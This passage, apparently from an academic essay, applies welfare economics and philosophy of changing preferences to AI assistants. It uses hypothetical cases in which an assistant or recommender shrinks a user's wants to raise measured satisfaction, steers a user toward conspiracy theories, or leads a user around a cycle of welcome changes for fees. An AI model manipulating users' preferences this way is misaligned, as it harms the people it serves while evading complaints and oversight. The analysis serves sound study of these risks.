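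On an objective-list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want them, such as health, education and friendship. Ruth has gained none of these, and she may be worse off in the long run because she has stopped looking for friends. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a related standard, which values a system by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to flourish. Ruan warns that an AI system could become very good at satisfying wants that it has helped to create or narrow. Economists could use such a standard to identify that failure, but somebody has to decide what flourishing includes, and economists wanted to leave that judgment to each person.

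If we judge the change in Ruth's preferences by the standard of fuller information, the verdict depends on why she dropped each want. She may have tried the piano and found it dull, or the assistant may have falsely convinced her that adults cannot learn to play. If she gave up only because her options were poor, her new wants are resigned preferences, and her contentment is weak evidence that she is doing well.

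Improving someone's preferences by some standard can also lower their satisfaction. A good teacher might give a contented student six new ambitions, so that the student goes from having four out of four wants satisfied to four out of ten. Few people would conclude that the teaching had done harm.

### Whether producers create the wants they satisfy

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith attacked preference satisfaction in *The Affluent Society* (1958), arguing that producers in rich countries create many of the wants that their goods satisfy, through advertising and by giving people more to envy. He called this the dependence effect. He concluded that if production creates a want, satisfying that want cannot justify the production. Galbraith imagined a man whom demons attack every morning with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. Finding him the goods would be admirable, unless he had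 raised the demons himself and his efforts to satisfy them stirred them up further.

Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that the conclusion does not follow. He argued that people learn nearly all their wants beyond food, shelter and sex from those around them. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any, but this does not make literature worthless. Hayek also denied that a producer determines what people want, because each producer is one influence among many and most of the others are outside its control.

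Hayek's point about literature refutes any argument that learned wants do not matter. His point about producers is an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others. Von Weizsäcker later turned a similar idea into a condition for treating preferences that others have influenced as a guide to welfare. According to *Endogenous preferences*, a 2023 article in the journal Constitutional Political Economy, he accepts such preferences if the influences compete, but not if one influencer has a monopoly.

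Stigler and Becker, whose 1977 paper *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* treats tastes as unchanging, would reject the premise that Galbraith and Hayek share. When someone listens to more music the more they have already heard, Stigler and Becker say that the person's taste for musical enjoyment has stayed the same. Past listening has built up a skill, so an hour of music now produces more enjoyment. They similarly explain advertising as changing what consumers know or believe about a product, not what they ultimately want.

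This approach discourages lazy explanations, because a change of taste can "explain" any behavior. Von Weizsäcker sympathizes with it as a way of explaining behavior but notes that welfare economics instead uses preferences to represent the choices a free person is entitled to make. The approach is also hard to test, because almost any change in behavior fits a supposedly fixed taste that is abstract enough. Stigler and Becker could describe Ruth as someone with a constant desire for fulfillment who has changed her beliefs about how to achieve it, or whose skills now suit other pursuits. Neither description would show whether losing the six wants was good for her.

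### An advertisement judged by old tastes and new

Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, instead assume that advertising changes tastes. They judge the result twice, first by people's tastes before the advertising and then by their tastes after it. If the two judgments agree, nobody needs to decide which tastes are right. They find that the market produces too much of this advertising even by the tastes it creates, and even if the advertiser's monopoly profits count toward welfare.

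An invented example shows how this can happen. A firm with a monopoly sells a drink that costs $2 a liter to make. After buying q liters, its only customer values a little more at 10 − q dollars per liter. The firm earns the most by selling 4 liters at $6 a liter, for a profit of $16. It can also spend $7 on an advertisement that raises the customer's value for a little more to 12 − q dollars per liter. It would then earn the most by selling 5 liters at $7 a liter, for a profit of $25 before paying for the advertisement. The firm advertises because its profit after that cost is $2 higher.

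The table shows the value of the drink to the customer minus the cost of making it, which is the total that the firm and the customer share.

| Tastes used to judge | Before the advertisement | After the advertisement | Change, less the $7 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tastes throughout | $24.00 | $27.50 | −$3.50 |
| New tastes throughout | $32.00 | $37.50 | −$1.50 |
| Old tastes before, new tastes after | $24.00 | $37.50 | +$6.50 |

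The advertisement is wasteful by both the old tastes and the new ones. The firm buys it anyway because part of its extra revenue is a $4 transfer from the customer, who now pays a dollar more for each of the first 4 liters. Their only joint gain is from the fifth liter, which is worth $7.50 to the customer by the new tastes and costs $2 to make. That gain of $5.50 is less than the $7 spent on the advertisement.

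The last row counts the customer's greater liking for the drink as a benefit in itself, which is the same mistake that made Ruth seem better off. In standard theory, the two figures have no common scale because they reflect different tastes, so the difference between them can't show that the customer has gained, although an advertiser could object that the customer now enjoys every liter more. Counting the difference would also justify paying for advertisements that made people value what they already had more highly, even if they gained nothing else.

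Shapiro (1980) showed in *Advertising and Welfare*, a comment on Dixit and Norman's paper, that the result can fail with more than one consumer. Dixit and Norman assume that the distribution of goods before the advertising was already efficient, judged by people's new tastes. If it was not, advertising can help by moving goods to the people who now value them more.

Suppose two customers with the original tastes buy 4 liters each at $6. An advertisement appeals to one of them, whose valuation rises to 12 − q, and annoys the other, whose valuation falls to 8 − q. The price stays at $6, and they buy 6 liters and 2 liters respectively. The firm gains nothing, but this distribution is worth $4 more than the equal one by the customers' new tastes and $4 less by their old tastes. The two standards therefore disagree, and the comparability problem returns.

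The method therefore gives a clear answer only when both sets of tastes lead to the same verdict. In Bob's case they do not.

### Preferences about preferences

A meta-preference, which is a preference about one's own preferences, might resolve a conflict between a person's old and new tastes. The economist Amartya Sen proposed in 1977 that people rank their possible preference rankings as well as outcomes. For example, someone can enjoy smoking and still wish they didn't. In *Preference Pollution* (2001), David George argued that markets give people desires they would rather not have, and treated this as a market failure. A seller who creates such a desire harms the person without compensating them.

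By this standard, whether the assistant helped Ruth depends on what she thought of the six wants while she still had them. If she had hoped to become a person of simpler needs, the assistant has given her something she wanted. If she wanted to keep her ambition to play the piano, the assistant has taken something from her, however content she is now. This standard, unlike an objective list, does not require anyone else to decide what a good life contains.

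Becker's later work, which von Weizsäcker groups with Sen's, gives each person a deeper utility function that includes their past experience and the influence of others. Their everyday tastes can change while this deeper function stays the same. Von Weizsäcker objects that such theories bring back fixed preferences at a higher level, because they assume that meta-preferences do not change. This assumption makes a person's decisions as predictable as if their ordinary preferences had never changed.

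Despite this objection, meta-preferences might still be a useful standard if they are more stable than tastes, but proponents of the approach have to establish that they are. An assistant that can make Ruth stop wanting to play the piano might also make her glad to have stopped, and then her meta-preferences before and after could disagree just as her tastes do.

Von Weizsäcker still needs some meta-preferences. In 2005 he wrote that some comparison across different tastes is necessary and that he wanted to keep it to a minimum. He assumes only that people would choose a course of steady improvement over staying where they are, even knowing that their tastes will change along the way. This assumption is easier to accept than a complete ranking of possible selves, but we can answer fewer questions with it. For example, we can't use it directly to decide whether Ruth should have kept her six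 wants.

### From satisfaction to opportunity

Another response is to look for a person's true preferences beneath the ones that circumstances produce. Behavioral economists who do this suppose that the utility people reveal by choosing x in circumstances f has two parts,

U(x, f) = V(x) + b(x, f),

where V is the person's true valuation and b is the bias that the circumstances add. If they can estimate b, they can subtract it. This is how some of them justify nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that steer people without removing options or noticeably changing their costs. A cafeteria that puts fruit in front of cake may be helping its customers to follow V.

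The economist Robert Sugden objects that nothing in human psychology corresponds to V. The method assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, whose preferences are complete and consistent before bias distorts them. Thoma similarly argues that even if rationality requires people to adopt precise preferences, people with vague attitudes do not necessarily have a precise true welfare for economists to measure.

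Sugden proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whatever preferences people turn out to have. Viktor Vanberg, another economist, similarly judges procedures rather than outcomes. He asks whether people chose voluntarily and with adequate information, and he holds that people can base their choices only on their present preferences. Neither approach requires comparing satisfaction before and after a change of taste, so the comparability problem does not arise.

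If Ruth can still take piano lessons and move nearer to her sister, she has the same opportunities as before, so Sugden's criterion gives no reason to call her better or worse off. That will not satisfy anyone who thinks something went wrong when the assistant talked her out of wanting these things, though it will satisfy those who think her wants should be left to her.

*Endogenous preferences* uses a medical experiment to question Vanberg's emphasis on information. Terminally ill patients chose between care aimed at comfort and care aimed at prolonging life. The researchers randomly varied which option, if any, was already ticked on the form. When comfort care was ticked, 77% of patients chose it, compared with 66% when neither option was ticked and 43% when life-prolonging care was. The researchers then told the patients about the experiment and invited them to reconsider. Only 2 of 132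 changed their choice.

Patients in every group had the same two options, and all eventually knew how the form had been designed. Yet much of the difference between the groups came from a tick someone else had made. Many patients may have found both options acceptable and so had little reason to switch, but in that case they had no firm preference for the procedure to respect. *Endogenous preferences* concludes that people also need to be able to examine how their preferences formed, and that simply adding options can make this harder by overwhelming them.

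### When everything else a person values moves too

The article that describes Ljubljana's streets argues that the more promising ways of choosing between a person's conflicting preferences work only for small interventions. One method counts the preference that best fits the rest of the person's attitudes. Simon, for example, always takes cake in his work cafeteria but regrets it when he is training for a marathon. A preference for fruit fits better with his regret and his wish to run well, so the method counts that preference.

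This works because moving the cake does not change Simon's wish to run a marathon. But closing a city center to cars might change how much people like being outdoors and how much they value a fast journey. The old and new preferences could then each fit the attitudes people held at the time. Other methods, which appeal to a person's deeper values, face the same problem if those values also change.

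An assistant could fall on either side of this line. A single suggestion is as minor as the position of a cake, but it may be one of thousands. Rahman and colleagues found brief shifts in values, which do not show that the effects accumulate. If effects do accumulate, many small interventions could have the effect of a large one, and a method that works for each suggestion separately would fail for a year of suggestions taken together.

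The article itself proposes that economists treat a person's preferences as a range, excluding circumstances in which the person misunderstands the options. Suppose Simon would sell his football tickets for €20 when he is thinking about his career, for €30 when he is thinking about the match, and for €100 when he mistakenly believes that they are for seats. The €100 does not count, so the tickets are worth between €20 and €30 to him. He would clearly benefit from getting them for €10.

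The range often doesn't settle whether a policy benefits someone. For example, an energy-saving appliance might offer an even chance of gaining €1,500 or losing €1,000. Someone who gives losses the same weight as gains values this at €250, while someone who counts losses double values it at −€250. A rule allowing only such appliances might make the gamble seem normal, so that a person who used to count losses double starts to weigh them the same as gains. In such cases, the article follows Hausman and McPherson in treating preferences as evidence about welfare. Other evidence can then decide the matter, provided that the verdict stays within the range. This limit stops officials from imposing a benefit that the person would not recognize in any circumstances.

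The proposal handles the drink advertisement well because both values in the range, −$3.50 and −$1.50, are losses. It is less suited to a system that can create new preferences. Each taste an assistant induces widens the range unless there is a reason to exclude it, and a wider range permits more actions. A taste based on false beliefs can be excluded, but if an assistant made Bob enjoy conspiracy theories as entertainment without deceiving him, it would add a permissible way of valuing them.

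### From the advertiser to the assistant

Two 2026 papers examine these problems in economies with very capable AI systems. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, reexamines the First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics. According to the theorem, competition under certain conditions, such as complete markets, leads to an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Perrier points out that the theorem takes preferences as given and assumes that the person who chooses is also the person whose welfare counts. He argues that satisfying a preference somebody else induced is not equivalent to satisfying one a person formed for themselves.

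The companion paper, on the theorem's counterpart about redistribution, introduces the manipulation externality. An ordinary externality is a side effect that prices leave out, such as smoke from a factory. In a manipulation externality, one agent alters the process that forms another's preferences, and no price, compensation or rule covers the change. Perrier observes that this is unusual because it affects the preferences economists use to measure welfare.

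Perrier classes some preference changes as benign, including those that come from a person's own learning or from public information. A change is also benign if the person, judging by their new preferences, still would not prefer anything else they can afford to what they have. This definition suits his purpose, which is to find out whether prices can still sustain an outcome, but it would be too weak as a test of whether someone is better off. Ruth's loss of six wants could pass it because she is now content with what she has.

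An advertiser and an assistant can both change tastes, but they often gain from opposite changes. A firm that sells goods benefits when people want more of them, which is why Galbraith worried about too many wants. An assistant trained on its user's satisfaction can benefit when the user wants less. The advertiser would like to take Ruth from four wants, all satisfied, to ten wants with only four satisfied, while the assistant's training could reward the reverse change. Dixit and Norman's argument would miss this problem because it relies on the customer losing through a higher price, and the assistant need not charge Ruth anything.

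The assistant also learns far more about each person than an advertiser does. An advertiser that shows everyone the same film mainly learns whether sales rise. An assistant sees how one person responds to each remark and can adjust the next one. The model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to treat some simulated users differently from others. Hayek's reply to Galbraith is less reassuring here, because one influence can respond to all the others. If Ruth's sister encourages her to take up the piano, the assistant hears about it and can respond to it.

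Competition between companies would not necessarily restore the balance. Ruth might choose among twenty assistants, but the one she picks may then filter her news, draft her messages and discuss her plans. Von Weizsäcker's condition concerns the influences on her preferences, so other people and sources must still reach her, even if she had many assistants to choose from.

Finally, an assistant acts for the person it influences. Perrier calls a system in this role a delegate and defines its divergence as D = U − W, where U is the delegate's objective and W is the welfare of the person it acts for. When an assistant orders Ruth's groceries or declines an invitation for her, the choice reflects U. Economists who infer her preferences from such choices may be measuring the assistant's objective instead of hers. Sugden and Vanberg face a similar difficulty, since Ruth has neither used nor refused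 an opportunity that only the assistant considers.

Acting for one person also has advantages. An assistant can ask her what she thinks of her own wants before it affects them, and it has a duty to serve her, whereas an advertiser owes its audience little beyond honesty. The assistant could record that Ruth hoped to stay interested in the piano and remind her when her interest faded. Whether it should still remind her after she says she no longer cares depends on whether her earlier or her later self has the authority to decide.

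## When a series of welcome changes counts as progress

One way to avoid choosing between Ruth's earlier and later selves is to look at how she changed from one to the other. Suppose her life changes in steps, and she welcomes each step given the preferences she has at the time. If such steps can lead from one way of life to another but never back, the second is arguably better, even if Ruth would have refused to switch to it directly. Von Weizsäcker bases his welfare economics on this idea, which works only if tastes change in a particular way.

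### Tastes that follow consumption

His simplest model divides time into periods, such as years, and in each period a person consumes a basket of goods, x. If they kept consuming x, their preferences would settle down. He calls the result the preferences induced by x, or ρ(x). In this model, settling takes exactly one period, so a person's preferences q in period t depend on the previous period's basket:

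q(t) = ρ(x(t − 1)).

Preferences are "adaptive" in von Weizsäcker's sense if, for every pair of baskets x and y, a person who prefers y to x when accustomed to x still prefers y to x once accustomed to y. For example, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. A contented Berliner may also come to prefer Paris after living there, so the condition allows tastes to change, but only in favor of what the person has. Fixed preferences meet the condition trivially.

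"Status-quo-adaptive" is a clearer name, because philosophers use "adaptive preferences" for resigned preferences. Von Weizsäcker sees a close relation between the two ideas, since people who scorn what they cannot get also end up favoring what they have. But his definition also covers people whose options are good, such as someone who moves to a better home and grows fond of it, so fitting the definition is no reason to distrust a preference.

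His evidence includes the endowment effect. If half the students in a class receive coffee mugs, the owners typically demand more money for a mug than the others will pay. Studies of consumer demand also find that people tend to want more of what they have consumed before. This holds even for food if consumption is measured over a day or more, although a meal reduces the desire for food in the short term.

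### Steps that do not lead back

An improvement sequence is a series of baskets in which the person prefers each basket to the one before it, according to the preferences the earlier basket induced. The sequence is circular if it returns to its starting point.

A series of welcome changes can easily lead back to where it started when people value things less because they own them. Von Weizsäcker (2012), in *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*, imagines selling his piano for €500, finding that he now values a piano at €700, and buying it back at that price. If somebody then gives him €200, he is back where he began, although he welcomed every step. Without the gift, he has lost €200 to whoever traded with him. He argues that learning and evolution would tend to eliminate such tastes, because other people could exploit them.

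An invented example, modeled on one of his, shows how status-quo-adaptive tastes behave instead. A listener hears j hours of jazz and f hours of folk a month. Their dissatisfaction is w/j + 1/f, where w is last month's ratio of jazz to folk, so raising the share of jazz one month makes jazz matter more to them the next. The table gives their dissatisfaction with three mixes. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because each row reflects different tastes.

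| Mix the listener is used to | 4 jazz, 4 folk | 12 jazz, 3 folk | 32 jazz, 2 folk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 jazz, 4 folk | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 12 jazz, 3 folk | 1.25 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 32 jazz, 2 folk | 4.25 | 1.67 | 1.00 |

A listener used to either the first or the last mix would refuse to switch directly to the other, which is the comparability problem again. But a listener who starts with the first mix would welcome a move to the middle one and then a move to the last, and no series of welcome moves leads back to the first.

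### The two theorems

Theorem 1 generalizes this result. If preferences are status-quo-adaptive and meet three further conditions, no improvement sequence is circular:

- **Continuity:** A small enough change in the baskets or in the person's tastes does not reverse a strict preference.
- **Non-satiation:** The person always prefers more of every good.
- **Regularity:** With two goods, take all the baskets that a person values exactly as much as a given basket. If their tastes change, the new set of equally valued baskets either is identical to the old one or shares only the given basket with it. With more goods, there is an extra requirement. If a person can improve from x to z by way of y, some mixture of x and z must also work as the intermediate step.

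The full proof is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for a special case. Let U(x; q) be the utility of basket x to a person with preferences q, and suppose that utilities are comparable across tastes. Suppose also that people get the most from any basket once they are used to it, so U(x; ρ(x)) ≥ U(x; q) for every q. Then for any improvement sequence x<sub>0</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>T</sub>,

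U(x<sub>0</sub>; ρ(x<sub>0</sub>)) < U(x<sub>1</sub>; ρ(x<sub>0</sub>)) ≤ U(x<sub>1</sub>; ρ(x<sub>1</sub>)) < U(x<sub>2</sub>; ρ(x<sub>1</sub>)) ≤ … ≤ U(x<sub>T</sub>; ρ(x<sub>T</sub>)).

Each "<" marks a change the person welcomes, and each "≤" marks the effect of getting used to it. If the last basket were the same as the first, its utility would be greater than itself, so the sequence cannot return to its starting point. This argument relies on the comparison across tastes that von Weizsäcker elsewhere calls meaningless. He offers it only as an aid to intuition, and the full proof uses rankings alone.

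Theorem 2 starts from the absence of circles. It keeps continuity and non-satiation, and it adds that a person with a constant budget and constant prices always ends up buying the same basket, whatever their initial tastes. Under these conditions there is a fixed function V, which von Weizsäcker calls a quasi-utility function, such that

V(y) > V(x) if and only if some improvement sequence leads from x to y.

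It also follows that the person's preferences are status-quo-adaptive.

The proof uses what people buy in the long run. If prices change and a shopper chooses a new basket although they could still afford the old one, that step is welcome. Their tastes then adjust, and they may choose differently next time. That step is welcome too, because they could have bought the same basket again. Long-run choices therefore form improvement sequences, and if those sequences never cycle, the choices are consistent enough for a single fixed function to describe them.

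In the music example, V is j × f, which is 16, 36 and 64 for the three mixes. For any new mix (j′, f′), dissatisfaction is at least 2√(w/(j′f′)), while staying with the current mix gives exactly 2√(w/(jf)). The listener can therefore prefer the new mix only if its product is higher. Conversely, the listener can reach any mix with a higher product through small enough steps. The formula for V stays the same even though the listener's tastes change every month.

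Theorem 2 fails if a person's long-run choices depend on where they start. The person may then settle on one basket even though another that costs no more is better by the standard of improvement sequences. Reaching the better basket might require a larger budget for a while, and they may have no wish to start. Von Weizsäcker suspects this happens with health systems. The British, Germans and Swiss all complain about their own system, but he expects large majorities in each country would vote to keep it.

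### A circle of welcome changes

Preferences can be status-quo-adaptive and still allow circles if the other conditions fail. Von Weizsäcker shows this with a person who has only three possible baskets.

| Basket the person is used to | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

Each row is a consistent ranking. The preferences are also status-quo-adaptive. A person used to A prefers B to A, and still does once used to B. The same holds for the moves from B to C and from C to A. Yet a person who starts with A will welcome B, then C, then A again.

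*Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker, 2014) states in its summary that improvement sequences avoid circles "if and only if" preferences are adaptive. The three baskets show how much the "if" depends on the other conditions, because three separate options leave no mixtures or small adjustments for those conditions to apply to. Von Weizsäcker accepts that his earlier proof of a fixed V does not carry over directly to goods that come in whole numbers.

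Von Weizsäcker was writing about consumers, so applying this circle to an AI assistant is an inference from his model. Suppose A, B and C are three ways for Ruth to spend her evenings, and her assistant suggests a change only if she would currently prefer it. After accepting three suggestions, she is back where she began. If she loses money or friends with each change, she is worse off than if the assistant had suggested nothing. An assistant that earned a small fee for each change could lead her around the circle indefinitely without breaking its rule.

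A developer who reviewed each suggestion separately would find nothing wrong. The assistant would have to remember where Ruth had been to notice the circle, and even then it could not assume that she had been harmed. Some people like variety. Von Weizsäcker gives the example of someone who alternates between meat and fish, and he treats the whole cycle as one period. Ruth's three changes would be harmless if she wanted a rotation of evenings, but not if she thought each change was progress.

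The conditions are also least likely to hold for some of the assistant's most important suggestions. A listener can add a little jazz at a time, but Ruth must either accept a job in another city or turn it down. Von Weizsäcker (2017), in *The Normative Co‐evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy*, is convinced that the theory extends beyond baskets of goods, but that depends on finding conditions like continuity that fit choices such as Ruth's.

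### Whether the end point is better

The absence of circles does not imply that the end of an improvement sequence is better than its beginning. Von Weizsäcker connects the two using his Improvement Axiom, the assumption that people would choose steady improvement over staying where they are, provided they expect that improvement sequences never lead back to the start.

In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, a comment on the 2014 article, the economist Christoph Vanberg accepts that status-quo-adaptive preferences capture important features of human psychology, but points out that they also describe addiction. Drinking increases the taste for drink, so drinkers may welcome each increase when it comes. Someone who could foresee the whole course might well refuse to start, which would violate the axiom.

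Von Weizsäcker uses the taste for alcohol as an example of habit formation, so he can hardly exclude it from the theory. He could reply that the basket should include the drinker's health, and that a step towards illness would then be unwelcome. That reply works only if each drink does its damage immediately. If the damage comes years later, every step can still look like an improvement at the time. The axiom's proviso does not help either, since the drinker never returns to the start.

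Vanberg also objects that the axiom introduces "an entirely new kind" of preference. Everywhere else in the model, a person compares baskets at one moment, but the axiom requires them to compare whole sequences. If people can choose between sequences, it is unclear why an economist should rank single baskets for them. There also seems to be an assumption that the end of a preferred sequence is better than its beginning, even if the person does not think so at the beginning. Ruth might agree to a series of piano lessons because she expects to enjoy each one, without thinking that a pianist's life is better than her own.

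This assumption could justify coercion. In the music example, V ranks 32 hours of jazz and 2 of folk above 4 hours of each, although a listener used to the even mix would refuse the change. An official who treated V as the listener's true interest could impose the change, as a parent might force a child to play the piano. Vanberg considers this inconsistent with respect for individual liberty.

Von Weizsäcker's writings suggest some replies. In his 2012 lecture, he proposed that people should approve a project both by the preferences they have beforehand and by those they have afterwards. An imposed jump fails the first half of this test. His example of an authority that knows more than the person does is a doctor who advises a patient to live more healthily, and he notes that the patient may not seek the advice or follow it. In *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024), he still defends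 normative individualism, the principle of judging policies by people's own preferences, as indispensable to a free society.

These commitments count against coercion, but they make V harder to justify. Vanberg argues that if what matters is that people choose for themselves, economists do not need to know which option is truly better. People would then be entitled to choose even if their preferences were status-quo-adaptive.

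The 2017 article gives a better answer. It argues that people can treat their preferences as a guide only if following them does not lead in circles. The absence of circles supports letting people choose, and nobody has to override them for the sake of a higher V. This argument needs Theorem 1 but not the claim that every sequence ends better than it began, so it does not require calling the drinker's course progress.

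### When another agent chooses the steps

Theorem 1 covers every improvement sequence, whoever chooses the steps. If its conditions hold and tastes respond only to what a person consumes, an assistant cannot lead its user back to where they started through a series of suggestions the user welcomes. But Theorem 2 implies that the assistant can lead them to any basket with a higher V.

A listener used to 4 hours each of jazz and folk would welcome a series of steps to 32 hours of jazz and 2 of folk, and would equally welcome a series to 2 hours of jazz and 32 of folk. Both final mixes have a V of 64, so no improvement sequence connects them, and the listener will stay with whichever one they reach. If jazz earns the music service more money, the service can lead the listener to the jazz-heavy mix without ever making an unwelcome suggestion. It could also stop at a mix with a V of 17 when it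 could have offered one with a V of 64. The theorems compare the final mix with the starting mix, not with the other mixes the service could have led the listener to.

The condition that tastes respond only to consumption is also doubtful for an assistant, because it can talk to its user. Suppose the listener has reached 32 hours of jazz and 2 of folk, and the assistant then persuades them to care about the two genres as they did at the start, so that w is 1 again. By those tastes, their current mix scores 0.53 and the original one 0.50, so they welcome a return to 4 hours of each. Persuasion has completed a circle of welcome changes, even though the listener's tastes respond to consumption exactly as before.

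Von Weizsäcker treats imitation of other people as formally similar to getting used to a basket of goods, because people who copy their neighbors also come to favor what is around them. This does not obviously cover an assistant that chooses its arguments to steer the user toward particular preferences. For other influences, he relies on his condition that they compete.

Von Weizsäcker thinks that if many customers regret buying from door-to-door sellers, legislators may reasonably give them a right to return the goods. But regret is a poor warning when preferences are status-quo-adaptive because, by definition, a person who preferred y to x before the change still prefers y once they are used to it. An assistant that suggests only welcome changes may therefore hear no complaints, wherever its suggestions lead.

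A direct comparison leaves Bob's natural and converted states unranked, because each version of Bob prefers his own. Suppose a recommender finds a series of videos, each slightly more conspiratorial than the last, and Bob wants each one when it appears. If the theorems apply, V ranks his converted state above his natural one. Natural Bob's objection to becoming a conspiracy theorist would not affect the ranking, because the only test at each step is whether he wants the next video. A similar series could take tired Diana from her couch to regular exercise, and V would likewise rank her new state higher.

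## Which self's preferences the assistant should serve

With enough welcome suggestions, an assistant could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist or get Diana to exercise, and neither would complain afterwards. Whether either change was good depends on whether we go by the person's judgment before the change, their judgment after it, or some combination of the two. Philosophers asked this question about people's own decisions long before anyone asked it about AI assistants.

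### An ambition that would not survive success

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, considers someone whose strongest wish in youth was to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. Many other wants are conditional on lasting. A person who plans to have curry on Friday wants it only if they still feel like it then.

Carroll and colleagues adapt the case to an assistant. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his assistant could motivate him. If he did become a poet, he would dislike the life. The assistant can encourage him, which serves his present ambition but leaves his later self with a life he does not want, or stay quiet, which spares his later self but frustrates his present one.

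Two theories of rational choice that Parfit discusses can disagree here. According to the present-aim theory, people should act on what they want now, so Derek should write. According to the self-interest theory, he should do what is best for him over his whole life, which probably counts against poetry unless achieving a great ambition is good for him whether or not he enjoys it. Parfit also doubted that anyone could judge a life from outside time, because people always judge it at some moment, with the wants they have then. An assistant could store everything Derek has said about poetry since he was fifteen, but that record would not determine how to combine his opinions.

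### Wants that shrink to fit the options

Suppose Derek gives up his ambition without any help, after every magazine rejects him, and now says that poetry is pretentious. The philosopher Jon Elster discusses such changes in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which takes its title from the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because they are out of reach, but does not notice that this is the reason. Preferences formed in this way are resigned preferences, and Elster argues that we should not treat their satisfaction as a reliable measure of how well someone is doing.

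Elster distinguishes resignation from learning and from deliberate self-control, in which someone decides to stop longing for what they cannot have. One sign of resignation is that the want returns when the option becomes available again. If a magazine accepted Derek's poems and he then wanted to be a poet again, he had probably resigned himself. If he had tried a poet's life and found it dull, an acceptance letter should make little difference. An assistant could test for resignation by offering the option again, but the offer might itself create a new want, just as playing someone jazz to see whether they like it can start a habit.

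Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) replies that many such wants are rational. Nobody can pursue everything, and it is often wise to adjust one's aims to what one can achieve, as an injured runner does by taking up swimming. Bruckner judges a preference by whether the person endorses it on reflection, even if limited options produced it. If Derek admits that the rejections changed his mind and still prefers teaching on reflection, an assistant has good reason to help him teach. This test is less reliable if the assistant talked him out of poetry, because the assistant may also have influenced his reflection.

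### Lives that a person cannot judge in advance

Derek knows what he is choosing between, but in *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices people do not. Someone can fully learn what parenthood is like only by becoming a parent, which may also change what they value. The usual advice is to estimate how good each outcome would be and choose the best. Before having a child, a person cannot make that estimate from their own experience, and it is unclear whether they should use their present or future values. Paul suggests that people can instead decide whether they want to discover who they would become.

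An assistant with records of thousands of parents could predict how satisfied a new parent would be. This would reduce the first problem but not the second, because the predicted satisfaction would be measured by the parent's new values.

Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) considers someone who would prefer to be single if they married and married if they stayed single. Following their future preferences gives no stable answer, because each choice leads to a preference for the other. Bykvist proposes asking how the person would evaluate each life while living it, and disregarding how they would feel about the life they didn't lead.

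For example, suppose the person would rate marriage at 4 and single life at 6 if they married, but marriage at 9 and single life at 3 if they stayed single. Bykvist's approach compares the married person's 4 for marriage with the single person's 3 for single life, and so favors marriage. It ignores the 9 and the 6, which are ratings of a life the person is not leading.

This approach would probably spare Derek a career he would dislike, but it would also favor converting Bob, who scores his life as a conspiracy theorist at 100 per step and his natural life at 10. Carroll and colleagues point out that it assumes we can trust future selves' judgment, which is doubtful if an assistant has manipulated them.

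### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that a person facing a choice when their values may change should treat themselves as a collective of selves with different values, and choose by a weighted average of all those selves' utilities. He rejects other solutions, such as denying that utilities change or looking for one true utility function behind them. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he explains that he wrote the book after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child.

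If the weights w add up to 1, the value of an option o is

A(o) = w<sub>past</sub> u<sub>past</sub>(o) + w<sub>now</sub> u<sub>now</sub>(o) + w<sub>later</sub> u<sub>later,o</sub>(o),

where u<sub>later,o</sub> is the utility function the person would have later if they chose o. *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* adapts the rule to AI systems whose own goals people may need to change.

Suppose that Ruth is deciding whether to take a job in another city. Her selves score the two options as follows.

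| Self | Move | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth five years ago | 2 | 8 |
| Ruth now | 4 | 6 |
| Ruth in five years, if she has chosen that option | 10 | 7 |

With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, moving is worth 0.4 + 2.0 + 3.0 = 5.4 and staying is worth 1.6 + 3.0 + 2.1 = 6.7, so she should stay. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, moving is worth 7.4 and staying is worth 6.8, so she should move.

The calculation assumes that all these selves use the same scale. If the later Ruth who moved rated the same enthusiasm 5 instead of 10, moving would be worth only 4.4 with the second set of weights, and Ruth should stay. That later self would still rank the options the same way, so the advice depends on comparing how strongly selves with different tastes feel, which rankings alone don't show.

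The weights are also hard to justify. Nothing in the table determines them, and Ruth's selves might disagree about them too. Carroll and colleagues add that if a person sets new weights at every decision, even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans. Ruth might give her later self a weight of 0.6 and move, then a year later give her past self more weight and move back. They also doubt that weights and utilities can be separated. When natural Bob gave a score of −100, he may already have taken into account that he would be a happy conspiracy theorist. Giving that happy self a further weight would overrule the judgment natural Bob has already made about him.

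Ruth's choice also decides which later self exists. The score of 10 comes from someone who will never exist if she stays. An assistant that chose for her could raise the total by producing a later Ruth who is very easy to please. Pettigrew considers a similar problem with nudges, where a person may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. Giving less weight to selves that the assistant produced by manipulation would help, but would require a separate account of what counts as manipulation.

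Pettigrew's rule is meant for people making their own decisions. If Ruth gives her future self a weight of 0.6, she takes a risk with her own life. An assistant that chose the weight for her would be deciding how far her present wishes can be overruled. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that philosophers have written at length about what changing preferences mean for rational choice but very little about what they mean for autonomy.

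### Serving the last self

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an assistant could maximize. One is real-time reward, which scores each step by the person's state at that step and favors converting Bob. The other seven use different selves as judges or restrict what the assistant may do.

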